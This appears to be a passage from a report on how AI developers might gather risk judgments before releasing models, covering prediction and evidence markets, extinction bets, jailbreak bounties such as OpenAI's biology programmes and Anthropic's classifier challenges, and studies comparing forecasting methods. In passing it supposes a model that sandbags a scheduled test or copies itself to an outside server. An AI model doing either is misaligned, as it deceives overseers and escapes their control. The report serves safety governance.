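- a post about the project appears on the forum LessWrong within six months and gains at least 50 upvotes in its first month
- the post gains at least 150 upvotes in that month
- the team puts a paper online within nine months
- one of three leading machine-learning conferences accepts the paper within six months of that
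- other papers cite it at least ten times within a year

A reader asked whether Geodesic would pick some projects at random. Geodesic declined, arguing that the proposals were similar kinds of action and that the mentors would themselves be trading. The second reason is a fair answer to the problem of causation, since a choice reveals little if the people making it have already put their knowledge into the price. But it does not solve the problem of Chen and colleagues' hiring manager. A trader who knew that one proposal was underrated would still earn nothing unless Geodesic chose it, and so had a reason to make the others look worse. Geodesic could have chosen at random with little risk, because the worst result was a mediocre project.

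Another reader worried that using upvotes as a measure would tempt people to chase them. Geodesic replied that the mentors and students gained nothing extra from a popular post. Geodesic also said it would cancel a market if anyone seriously manipulated the measure.

The projects were due to start on 1 December 2025. A paper could appear as late as September 2026 and then has a year to collect citations, so the last results may not arrive until September 2027. They will cover only the three chosen projects. Geodesic planned to reverse all trades on the other six, and nobody will learn how those would have done. Three successes would be encouraging, but they could not show that the markets led to better choices than the mentors would have made without them.

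### Events that happen whatever the company decides

The other way to avoid cancelled bets is to settle them on something that people will observe even if the company withholds the model. Each option replaces the question "will this model do harm?" with a narrower one:

| What settles the bet | What people observe | Who could bias it | Risk it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident after release | Harm in public use | Staff who classify incidents | All danger from withheld models |
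| Contained trial | Failures under restrictions | Staff who design and run the trial | Harm that needs real attackers, many users or more time |
| Scheduled test | A result on a fixed date | The testers, or a model that underperforms on purpose | Dangers for which nobody has written a test |
| Panel's later verdict | A judgement by experts | Whoever picks the panel and supplies its evidence | Dangers that the panel also misses |
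| Final forecaster's report | The last estimate in a series | Forecasters who agree on their answers beforehand | Mistakes that all the forecasters share |
| Submitted evidence | The balance of accepted items | Whoever holds most of the evidence, and the judge who accepts it | Anything that nobody submits, and rare but decisive items |

A bet on the result of a scheduled test is the easiest to run. Many dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can complete a harmful task, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and engineers can have the result before the company decides whether to release the model. The company has to set the task, the tools and the pass mark before trading starts, to avoid the doubts about wording that arose over the METR question in the adversarial collaboration.

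Betting on a test result that will arrive next week can still be useful, because the forecasts can reveal a faulty test. If engineers who have used a model for a month give it a 70% chance of passing a hacking test and it fails badly, the company should check whether the testers gave it the right tools and whether the model was sandbagging.

Forecasts can also help a company choose which tests to run. Chen and colleagues' repair endangers no one here, because a random draw of tests can at most waste a week. Suppose the company has ideas for 20 tests and time for four. It opens a market on each at 50%, draws four at random, and multiplies the payments on those four by five. It risks at most about $1,390 (4 × 5 × 100 ln 2), the same as if it ran all 20 tests and paid ordinary amounts. It can give the tests with the most worrying prices a better chance of being drawn and a smaller multiplier,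 as long as every test keeps some chance.

A panel can consider dangers that no single test covers. The company might ask three outside experts to study the model for a year and then rule on whether the original release plan was unsafe. But people who bet on a verdict are forecasting the panel as well as the model. Suppose the panel would condemn 70% of dangerous models and, by mistake, 10% of safe ones. A reviewer who thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is dangerous should then put the chance of a guilty verdict at

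0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 10% = 28%,

while one who thinks the chance is 2% should say about 11%. The gap between them has shrunk from 28 percentage points to 17, and even the unworried reviewer's price is above the 10% limit. The company would need to know the panel's error rates to translate the price back into a risk. If traders expect the panel to favour the company, a low price may mean only that.

The panel should rule before it sees the price, because it might be tempted to follow it. The company also has to preserve the logs of a model it has withheld, and it has little reason to spend money studying a product it will never sell.

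### Letting the last forecaster settle the bets

Srinivasan and colleagues designed a market that needs no outcome at all. People give their estimates one at a time, and each sees all the earlier ones. After every estimate the program ends the market with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. It then treats the last estimate as a stand-in for the truth. The last few people, *k* of them, receive a flat fee. Everybody else receives

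*b* [*r* ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀))],

where *q* is the person's own estimate, *q*₀ the one before it and *r* the last one. This is the logarithmic scoring rule with *r* in place of the outcome. With *b* at 100, the reviewer who moves the estimate from 2% to 30% earns about $42 if the last person says 25%, and loses about $25 if the last person says 3%. She comes out ahead if the final figure is above about 11%.

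She might try to mislead the people who come after her, because she gains if the last estimate ends up close to hers. Srinivasan and colleagues show that this stops being worthwhile when enough people with fresh information follow her, since their knowledge drowns out her influence. Under their assumptions, nobody can gain by being the only one to lie. They assume that:

- everyone is rational and indifferent to risk, and everyone knows this
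- everyone starts with the same view of how likely the outcome and each possible piece of private information are
- each piece of information leads to a different estimate, so that later people can work out what earlier ones knew
- once the truth is fixed, one person's information tells you nothing about another's
- every person's information is worth at least a minimum amount, and nobody's is close to conclusive

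A panel of twelve is too small for this guarantee. Suppose each person has one independent clue that points the right way 80% of the time. By Srinivasan and colleagues' formula, 21 more people must follow the reviewer to ensure that, whatever she reports, her expectation of the last estimate is within one percentage point of her own belief. If the clues are right only 70% of the time, 45 people must follow her.

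Reviewers of an AI model are also unlikely to have independent information, and the market would reward them for all making the same mistake. A reviewer who thinks her colleagues will ignore the logs would earn more by giving the answer she expects from them.

The proof also considers only one person changing strategy at a time. If a group of friends agree beforehand to say 99%, the one who moves the estimate from 2% to 99% earns about $382 when the others repeat the figure, whether or not the model is dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues accept that their market has other stable outcomes, such as everybody giving the same estimate regardless of what they know. They consider these less plausible, partly because people who only repeat the previous estimate earn nothing.

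*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical. It calls a market that settles on its own final price "a bubble without a fundamental value", because traders are betting only on one another. It describes a 2019 market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. The market's accuracy is not evidence for self-resolving markets, because the traders believed the replications would settle their bets. Srinivasan and colleagues themselves call experiments on their design the most important next step.

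### Settling on evidence

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, June 2026) proposes paying people for evidence as well as for bets. Its main example asks which of several language models is best at a task. A piece of evidence is a question with its correct answer, and it supports every model that answers correctly. Once a set number of pieces has arrived, the program calculates what share of them supports each model. It then draws the winner by lottery, giving better odds to models with larger shares.

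This could supply the reasons that an ordinary price leaves out. The reviewer who has read the logs would be paid for submitting them, and her ten colleagues could then read them. The program lowers *b* as good evidence comes in, which gives the submitter a profit even if she places no bet. The reward is larger when the market is more uncertain. By the market's odds, evidence that lowers *b* from 100 to 90 is worth about $6.90 when the price is 50%, but about $1 when it is 2%. The reward for logs is therefore smallest when nearly everyone thinks the model is safe, although the reviewer can add to it by betting that the logs will change people's minds.

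Hossain and colleagues prove that, when the evidence settles the bets, nobody can gain more than a small amount by holding some of it back. They assume that:

- people already have their evidence, so it costs them nothing to gather
- they can withhold evidence but cannot forge or alter it
- the program grades its quality correctly

The guarantee makes the result less clear. Suppose the two possible answers are "dangerous" and "safe enough", and that 30 of 100 pieces of evidence support the first and 70 the second. The lottery weights each answer by *e* raised to the power of its share divided by *τ*, a number the organiser chooses. With *τ* at 0.1, "dangerous" wins 1.8% of the time, but someone who holds 20 of the pieces can change the odds a lot by withholding some. Hossain and colleagues' formula requires a *τ* of at least 4 to guarantee that this person cannot shift either answer's chance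 by more than 2.5 percentage points. "Dangerous" then wins 47.5% of the time, which is close to a coin toss. Hossain and colleagues reply that the organiser can draw its own conclusion from the evidence and use the lottery only to pay people. In a release review, though, the developer usually holds the most evidence and may have nearly all of it.

Counting pieces of evidence is a poor way to decide whether a model is safe, because 99 logs of ordinary behaviour do not cancel out one that shows the model copying itself to an outside server. Counting makes sense for judging which model answers more questions correctly.

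The assumption that nobody can forge evidence depends on someone checking the evidence. Hossain and colleagues rule out the other traders, who would approve whatever helped their own bets, and give the job to a language model. Anyone who thinks the model has made a mistake can bid for the right to challenge it, staking money and submitting a written argument. The challenger loses the money if the model does not reverse its decision. They concede that the model remains a single point of failure.

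Their design also works when an outside event settles the bets. Traders then do best by submitting all their evidence and betting on their true beliefs, and the small exception no longer applies. The judge's errors do less harm because they affect only how much people earn. A company could use a scheduled test to settle the bets, while the market pays reviewers to share their logs with one another.

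### Bets on extinction

Someone who bets that AI will cause human extinction can never collect, so a "yes" share in such a market is worthless to traders however likely they think extinction is. Its price should therefore be close to zero and provides no information about the risk.

The usual reply is to turn the bet into a loan. The sceptic pays now, and the worried person pays back a larger sum later if people are still alive. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

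The terms of such a loan are weaker evidence of the borrower's beliefs than they seem, because someone who needs cash might accept the same terms as someone who expects the world to end. If Yudkowsky could otherwise borrow $100 at 2% a year above inflation, he would owe about $129 after thirteen years. The bet is then a better deal for him only if he puts the chance of catastrophe above about 35%. If he could borrow only at 6%, the bet would be worth taking even if he saw no danger at all.

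The lender also has to trust the borrower to repay. The normal solution is for the borrower to lock up the repayment in advance, but the worried person values the loan only because she can use the money before the catastrophe. Locking up $200 to receive $100 would leave her with $100 less to use.

The method hardly works for small risks. If a lender and borrower agree that there is a 1% chance of extinction over the next ten years, they need to raise a 3% interest rate only to about 3.1%, and rates ordinarily vary by more than that between borrowers. A self-resolving market can pay people for estimates of extinction risk while they are still alive, but those payments depend on what other forecasters believe.

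## Rewards for demonstrating a failure

In a bounty, the developer promises money to anyone who can make the system fail in a stated way. A bounty is easier to settle than most bets on safety because critics have to demonstrate the failure before they get paid. It is a one-sided bet in which the critic risks time and the developer risks the prize. If nobody succeeds, the developer keeps the money and the critics earn nothing, even if one of them studied the system for a month and concluded that it is sound.

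Recent AI bounties have mostly paid for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give answers its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on a whole set of forbidden questions.

### From the rules to the payment

Anyone who runs a bounty has to settle six matters. The examples come mainly from OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025).

1. *Scope.* The developer names the system and the failure it will pay for. OpenAI's programme covered GPT-5 only and asked for one prompt that would get the model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical safety.
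2. *Eligibility.* OpenAI invited applications from researchers with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. Testers also need to know that their attacks are legal, which *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* lists among the common difficulties of software bounties.
3. *Proof.* Participants had to start from a clean chat and get the answers without triggering moderation.
4. *Judging.* Someone has to decide whether the demonstration meets the rules and whether another person reported the same flaw first.
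5. *Payment.* OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions with several prompts. It could give smaller awards for partial success.
6. *Disclosure.* The two sides agree who may learn about the flaw, and when. A tester could report a flaw and then sell it to criminals before the developer has fixed it. Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, suggests withholding part of the reward if attackers use the flaw in that interval.

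OpenAI had already released GPT-5 when it invited applications, so a successful claim could lead to better safeguards but could not affect the release decision.

### The meaning of an unclaimed prize

Researchers in software security have proposed using prizes to measure how hard a system is to attack. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) defines the "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw. He argues that if a tester sells a working attack for $10,000, the cost to break is at most $10,000, because a criminal could have bought the attack for the same price.

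To estimate a lower limit on the cost of finding a flaw, the developer offers a reward for every new flaw, repairs each one, and continues until the reports stop. By then, anyone who could find a flaw for less than the reward should have done so. The developer can save money by starting with a low reward and raising it over time. A tester who waits for a higher reward risks someone else reporting the flaw first.

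Ozment gives an example in which the reward starts at $100 and rises by $1 an hour (he writes "$1/day", but his totals require an hourly rate). Each report resets the reward. After two weeks without a report, it reaches $436 and the company releases its product. The company then restarts the reward at $250, and after 32 days without a report, it advertises the unclaimed reward of $1,018.

Ozment cautions that such a figure only approximates the cost to break. Testers must spend time learning the product whether or not they find anything, and the company may not know how many people are looking. He also expects a burst of new reports after release, because customers use a product in settings the testers did not reproduce.

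Suppose a company thinks a safeguard is equally likely to have a serious flaw or none. If there is a flaw, each expert who spends a week looking has an independent 10% chance of finding it. The company offers $25,000 and nobody claims it. What the company should conclude depends on how many experts tried:

| Experts who spent a week | Chance of no claim if there is a flaw | Chance of a flaw, given no claim |
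|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 45% |
| 20 | 12% | 11% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Three hundred beginners, each with a 0.01% chance of finding the flaw, would lower the company's estimate only from 50% to 49%. Twenty experts who all try the same methods would also provide less evidence than twenty who work independently.

The size of the prize affects who takes part. An expert who is the only entrant expects to win 50% × 10% × $25,000 = $1,250. If her week is worth $4,000, she will do something else. For twenty experts to cover their costs on average, the prize would have to be about $182,000, their combined cost of $80,000 divided by the 44% chance that at least one of them finds a flaw. If a $25,000 prize goes unclaimed, the reason might therefore be only that it was too small to make the search worthwhile.

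A claimed prize is much better evidence than an unclaimed one, since one valid demonstration proves that the flaw exists even if many people failed to find it. The prize amount is a less reliable measure of what an attack would cost, because some testers work partly for reputation or enjoyment, and many would never sell an attack to a criminal.

The price of an attack also does not measure how much harm it could do. Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006) quotes a researcher's claim that Russian groups had sold an attack on Windows for $4,000. The flaw was so serious that Microsoft patched it outside its normal schedule.

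### Contracts on whether someone will find a flaw

The economist Rainer Böhme proposed tradable contracts, called exploit derivatives, that would also reward people for confidence in a system. Anderson and Moore explain in *Information Security Economics* that the contracts come in pairs. One pays a fixed sum if nobody finds a flaw by a certain date, and the other pays if somebody does. An example from Böhme, quoted by ddanchev (2006), would pay €100 on 30 June 2006 if there was a way to remotely take full control of a computer running a specified version of the login program ssh.

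The security researcher who blogs as sirdarckcat describes a reviewer who examines a program and finds no flaws. She accepts $10 from a user and promises to pay $100 if a flaw appears within a year. She makes money on average if the chance of that is below 10%, whereas a bounty would have paid her nothing. Someone who does find a flaw can buy contracts that pay out if a flaw is discovered, then report the flaw and collect from the people who bet against its discovery.

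Böhme compared exploit derivatives with bug challenges, auctions, brokers who buy reports of flaws, and insurance. In the conclusion that Financial Cryptography quotes, he found both derivatives and insurance acceptable but thought derivatives had the advantage of being a timely indicator. A trading price can change every day, while a fixed prize gives no new information until someone claims it. He called his comparison a qualitative assessment and a starting point for discussion.

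These contracts pay according to whether someone *finds* a flaw by the deadline. Like an unclaimed prize, a low price for the discovery contract may therefore mean that few people are looking. The possible abuses sirdarckcat lists include spreading false rumours and introducing flaws on purpose.

### Anthropic's two challenges

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports two challenges to a safeguard that screens users' requests and a model's answers. In the first, private challenge, 183 people spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to defeat the safeguard. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one.

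That comes to about 16 hours per person. If one participant had won the full prize, the group would have earned an average of less than $5 an hour. Some people may have had better reasons than money to take part, but the prize alone gave a busy expert little reason to keep going. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests and cost a lot to run, so Anthropic built a more practical version.

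Anthropic opened that version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Two days after the start, it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Nobody passed every level in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. It paid both advertised prizes and gave extra awards to the other two participants, for a total of $55,000. If the challenge had ended after five days, both prizes would have gone unclaimed even though the safeguard had the same weaknesses.

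The different results do not show that the second version was weaker, because the questions, the number of participants and the time allowed had all changed. Public participants also had two advantages over a real attacker. An automated grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, while an attacker would have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic left the safeguard unchanged all week, although in ordinary use the company could repair it and investigate people who repeatedly triggered it.

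Afterwards, Anthropic corrected errors in the grading and promised to use what it had learned in future versions of the safeguard, but it did not name a specific fix.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has changed its terms twice since the GPT-5 programme, first in *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) and then in *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), which announced a continuing private programme on 9 July.

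| | GPT-5 programme | GPT-5.5 programme | Continuing programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| System in scope | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and later frontier models |
| Challenge | Ten questions | Five questions | A biosafety challenge set in advance |
| Top prize | $25,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Period | Applications from 25 August to 15 September 2025 | Applications from 23 April to 22 June 2026 | Ongoing |

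Doubling the prize should attract people whose time is worth more, which would make a long period without a claim more informative. Keeping the programme open could also help because, as Ozment points out, testers need to learn a product only once and have more reason to take part if they can reuse that knowledge. If the questions are equally difficult, an unclaimed prize is also stronger evidence with five questions than with ten.

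The GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 rules differ from Schechter's procedure for finding a lower limit on the cost to break. He would pay for every distinct flaw and continue until reports stopped. These rules promised the top prize only for the first universal jailbreak, so other testers would have had less reason to look for a second one after someone had won. An outsider would also need to know how many skilled people took part and how long they worked to interpret a period without a claim.

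### Disputes over judging, secrecy and scope

A strict definition of success can hide partial failures. Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic's private challenge counted only a single universal jailbreak, because a method that worked on some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. The public results support him, since all 339 people in Anthropic's count passed the first question but only four passed the last. A universal method is probably more useful to someone who needs help with every step of making a weapon, but someone who knows most of the steps may need only one answer.

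Judges can also disagree about whether a method is universal. One of the four successful participants in the public challenge had to feed in parts of the answer to pass the last question, and had to change the method substantially for some other questions. Anthropic called this a borderline case. The extra awards may have prevented an argument about money, but participants could not have counted on them.

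Another problem was that the automated grader, which compared each answer with one from a model that had no safeguards, refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on the fourth question. Anthropic found that running the grader again would have changed the result for 0.26% of all submissions. Most people who hit a refusal resubmitted, and Anthropic regraded the work of the two who had passed seven questions but not the eighth.

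A developer that judges claims against its own product saves money and avoids embarrassment by rejecting them. It might call a report a duplicate, understate the severity of a flaw, or close the programme early. Ozment recommends that a trusted third party hold the promised money, verify and rank reports, and pay the rewards. The developer would commit to running the programme for a minimum period or paying a minimum total.

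Confidentiality terms need a similar compromise. A company has a good reason to keep a working biology jailbreak secret, but if the terms also forbid participants from saying they succeeded, customers and regulators may believe a broken safeguard works. The company could keep the method secret and still publish the number of participants, the hours they worked, the number of successful claims and whether it had fixed the flaws.

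A developer can also make a reward hard to win through its choice of product, questions and dates. A method that worked on GPT-5.5 in another OpenAI product, but not in Codex Desktop, would not have qualified under the GPT-5.5 rules. Schechter notes that a company can measure the cost to break a competitor's product without the competitor's consent, by buying a flaw and having a trusted third party confirm the purchase. A regulator could offer a prize for breaking an AI safeguard and write the questions itself, if it had the power to make the testing legal.

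### Failures that nobody can demonstrate

A critic who thinks a safety case rests on an unsupported assumption has nothing to submit for a bounty, because a gap in an argument is not a failure of the system. It is also hard to claim a bounty for slow and social harms. If a chatbot gradually makes some users more isolated, the evidence would be a difference between large groups of people over many months, which no single conversation can show.

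Some failures are too dangerous to demonstrate. Proving that a model can help cause an epidemic would require starting one, so biology bounties instead pay testers for getting the model to answer questions. Experts may disagree about how much those answers would help a real attacker. A tester could show in a closed environment that a model will copy itself to another server, but the developer could reply that the model would behave differently outside that environment.

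Bounties are also poorly suited to the two worried reviewers in the running example. Their logs may record something that the model did once, without anyone provoking it. If they cannot make it happen again, they have no demonstration to submit, even if their 30% estimate is right. The company might also bar its own staff from claiming rewards, since an engineer who could profit from a flaw might plant one. But a ban would not stop every such scheme. Ozment warns that an engineer could team up with an outside tester, who would report the planted flaw so that both could profit.

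## Meetings, surveys and markets compared in tests

Researchers have compared several of these procedures by giving groups the same questions under different rules and scoring their answers. Most of these comparisons use forecasts or factual estimates, because the answers can be checked.

### How to score a probability

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a worried reviewer in the running example puts the chance of an incident at 30% and a colleague puts it at 2%. If an incident follows, she scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 and he scores (0.02 − 1)² ≈ 0.96. If there is no incident, she scores 0.09 and he scores 0.0004.

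A single result is weak evidence of who forecasts better, but an average over many questions is much stronger evidence. If the true chance of each event is 30%, one forecaster might expect an average squared gap between forecast and outcome of 0.21, and another 0.29 because their forecasts are further from 30%. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) shows that the expected difference between two people's scores depends only on how far their forecasts are from the true probabilities. It also notes that tournaments double the squared gap, so scores run from 0 to 2 and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.5.

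The Brier score barely penalizes errors in small probabilities. A forecaster who says 2% when the true chance is 6.7% scores only about 0.002 worse on average, yet that error would lead a company with a 5% limit to release a model it should withhold. A method can therefore score well on ordinary political questions without being able to tell a 2% risk from a 7% one.

### Small groups in the laboratory

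Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, gave 227 students ten factual questions that needed a percentage as the answer. One gave the share of Americans aged 65 and over in 1900 (4.1%) and asked for the share in 2000. Nearly all the groups had four to six members, and eleven groups used each method:

- Meeting groups sat round a table and agreed on an answer.
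- Nominal groups wrote private estimates, talked, and wrote private estimates again. (This version has no ranking step, so it resembles IDEA more than the nominal group technique described earlier.)
- Delphi groups exchanged anonymous estimates and comments by computer over two rounds.
- Market groups traded play money with an automated market maker, and the last price counted as their answer.

| Method | Average error (percentage points) | Compared with meetings on the ten questions |
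|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | Better on two, worse on none |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 | Better on one, worse on one |
| Market | 7.07 | Better on none, worse on three |
| Meeting | 7.21 | |

The overall differences between methods were not statistically significant, but with eleven groups per method the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Delphi was the only method that significantly improved on a simple average of its members' estimates from before they interacted. Traders found their method by far the hardest to use and were the least satisfied with it. Graefe and Armstrong suspect that the markets did poorly because traders could not explain why they were buying or selling.

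Unshared information and differences in rank make a release review difficult, and the students' task involved neither. Graefe and Armstrong expect meetings to do worse when either is present. The near-tie between methods in the student test is therefore weak evidence that an ordinary meeting would be enough for twelve reviewers, two of whom have read the worrying logs.

In *Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments*, Healy, Ledyard and colleagues (2008) divided the evidence among the members of each group. They put Caltech students in groups of three and secretly chose one of two coins, one that came up heads 20% of the time and one that did so 40% of the time. Each student privately saw a few flips of the chosen coin, and the group had to estimate the chance of heads. A harder version used three coins, two of them linked, in an order the students did not know. That gave eight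 possible combinations of heads and tails. The researchers scored each group on how far its estimate was from the one that all the flips together supported, so luck did not affect the score.

One experiment compared three kinds of betting with a repeated poll. In a double auction, traders deal only with one another. In a betting pool, as at a racetrack, the winners share the stakes. The third kind used Hanson's market maker. In each of the poll's five rounds, everyone stated probabilities and then saw the group's average. The final average determined everyone's pay.

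| Method | Error with two outcomes | Error with eight outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Double auction | 0.262 | 0.696 |
| Betting pool | 0.295 | 0.605 |
| Hanson's market maker | 0.419 | 0.527 |
| Repeated poll | 0.266 | 0.418 |

The auction and the poll did about equally well with two outcomes, but the auction did much worse than the poll with eight. The published version, *Prediction Markets*, also reports the result for eight outcomes. The poll's lead over Hanson's market maker in the harder task could have been due to chance.

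Healy and colleagues think incentives explain part of the poll's success. Its members all earned more when the final average was better, so nobody gained by misleading the others. They counted 14 people in the auction who pushed the estimate away from what the evidence supported and later moved it back, compared with three in the poll. Averaging also limited the harm one confused person could do, whereas in a market the last trader sets the price. In the harder task, the poll's last individual report was worse than average in 21 of 32 rounds, but its pooled prediction was worse than average in only eight.

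On the harder task, even the poll did better in only 31% of rounds than the probabilities students could have worked out before seeing any flips. A release review with a few informed people and many ways for the system to fail is probably more like that task than the simple one.

### Thousands of forecasters

Markets should do better with more traders. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, reports results from a tournament on world events, covering more than 2,400 people and 261 events. The researchers randomly assigned people either to a double-auction market or to a forecasting poll, where they stated probabilities and could update them. The market was more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts. But polls in which people worked in teams (of up to 15, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction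 Markets*) beat the market after the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions, when a warning is most useful.

The tournament's last season compared team polls with markets that used Hanson's market maker. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, ran each with an ordinary crowd of more than 400 people and with an elite crowd of 122 or 139, whose members had finished in the top 2% in an earlier season. These are the Brier scores for 136 questions, on the scale from 0 to 2:

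| | Ordinary crowd | Elite crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team poll | 0.203 | 0.156 |

Choosing better forecasters improved accuracy by about 21%. The difference between polls and markets was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The comparison between the two elite groups is less reliable because many elite forecasters chose their own method and most of the others stayed with the one they already knew.

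Atanasov and colleagues also measured calibration separately from discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The elite crowds were no better calibrated than the ordinary ones, so their advantage came entirely from discrimination. A company needs this ability when it decides which model to withhold.

The recalibration step helped win a forecasting tournament, but it could be dangerous if a company copied it. Averages tend to be too cautious when people hold different pieces of evidence that point the same way, so the researchers pushed them away from 50% by raising the odds to a power (1.5 for the ordinary teams). The twelve reviewers' mean of 6.7% is odds of about 1 to 14. Raised to the power 1.5, these become about 1 to 52, or 1.9%. The adjustment would move the estimate from above the company's limit to well below it, even though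 ten of the twelve reviewers know nothing about the logs.

A company can also combine markets with surveys. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, asked people who were trading on world events to state their beliefs as well. Prices and stated beliefs together were significantly more accurate than prices alone, so the traders knew things that their trades had not conveyed. Asking every trader for a probability and a reason would take a company little effort.

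The gains from choosing one sound method over another are often small. *Prediction Without Markets* compared methods on several thousand sports and film events. The Las Vegas betting market predicted professional football scores only 3% more accurately than a three-parameter statistical model and 1% more accurately than a poll of enthusiasts. Real-money markets can also be less accurate than other forecasts. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) examined 24 district contests in the 2024 US elections over six days of trading. The betting site Kalshi had a Brier score of 0.241, compared with 0.192 for the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.25.

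### Markets inside companies

A study by Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz, published in 2015, examined internal markets at Google, Ford and a large basic-materials company they called Firm X. Employees bet on matters such as sales and project outcomes. At all three firms, the markets' forecasts were more accurate than those of the company's own experts, with mean squared error up to 25% lower. The study is better evidence than a laboratory test that employees will reveal useful information through their trades, because the traders were betting at their real workplaces, where they answered to managers.

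The clearest flaw was optimism at Google, where employees overpriced outcomes that were good for the company. Earlier work on the same markets found more optimism among new staff and after the share price rose. An AI company preparing a major release has many recent hires and a rising valuation, so its safety market might well price the risk too low.

The bias in Google's market shrank over time as experienced and successful traders bet against it and weaker traders left. That correction depended on a steady supply of questions with quick answers, such as whether a product would ship on schedule. A market on serious incidents would settle too few questions for traders to learn much, and optimists who were wrong about a rare danger could keep winning bets for years.

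Internal markets have not clearly beaten simpler ways of asking staff. *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* reports a field experiment in which markets and Delphi did equally well on long-term forecasts. It also describes cognitive and organisational barriers that keep companies from using markets.

### Predicting which findings will replicate

Betting on scientific replications is closer to safety review, because traders have to judge whether a written claim will hold up in an independent test. For a 2015 paper, Anna Dreber and colleagues ran markets in which researchers bet on whether psychology findings would replicate. A price above 50% counted as a prediction that the finding would replicate. By that measure, the markets were right about 71% of 41 findings, compared with 58% for a survey of the same researchers before trading.

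The markets' advantage over surveys shrank when Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled 103 findings from four such projects in 2021. The markets were right 73% of the time, but their prices correlated with the results only slightly better than average survey answers did (0.58 versus 0.56), and surveys take much less effort to run.

Some newer markets include software traders. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, describe markets from April 2023 on 30 findings in six fields. Their software traders were not language models. They had learned from 402 earlier replications and bet according to 41 features of each paper, such as its statistics and its authors' records. In three fields, covering 15 findings, the researchers could compare all three kinds of market:

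| Traders | Average error | On the right side of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers only | 0.443 | 9 of 15 |
| Researchers and software | 0.453 | 7 of 15 |
| Software only | 0.484 | 8 of 15 |

A market that priced every finding at 50% would have an average error of 0.5, and none of these markets did much better. Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that mixed markets consistently matched or beat both alternatives, but on these averages researchers trading alone did slightly better. Fifteen findings are too few to establish a difference between any of the markets.

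The software-only markets priced all 30 findings above 50%, and 17 of the findings replicated, so the markets were right 57% of the time without rejecting anything. A reviewer who approved every AI release would have an even better record if most releases were safe, but would never stop a dangerous one.

### Structured techniques in intelligence analysis

Like safety reviewers, intelligence analysts judge rare, serious events from incomplete and secret evidence, often without finding out whether they were right. Many intelligence agencies teach "structured analytic techniques" meant to stop analysts from settling on a favourite explanation too early.

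The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. In the running example, the columns might be "faulty test set-up" and "the model really behaves this way".

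In a 2019 study, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use or not use the analysis of competing hypotheses on a task with known correct probabilities. Analysts trained in the technique did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced their bias towards a favoured explanation was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate.

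A related 2018 study by Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami found that untrained analysts were slightly more accurate than those using the technique. The researchers reduced the average error by 61% by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging across analysts.

One likely reason for the technique's poor results is that a table of ticks and crosses doesn't record how strong each piece of evidence is. Suppose three log entries each favour a faulty set-up by 1.2 to 1, and one favours real misbehaviour by 10 to 1. Counting the marks gives three to one for the fault. But if the entries are independent, multiplying the ratios gives 10 / 1.2³, or almost 6 to 1 for misbehaviour.

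As a broader explanation, Welton Chang and colleagues suggested in 2018 that dividing a judgment into dozens of small ones may add random error, because an analyst might answer each one differently on another day. Safety cases and defeater lists carry the same risk, although reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found that structured steps helped them develop doubts they already had.

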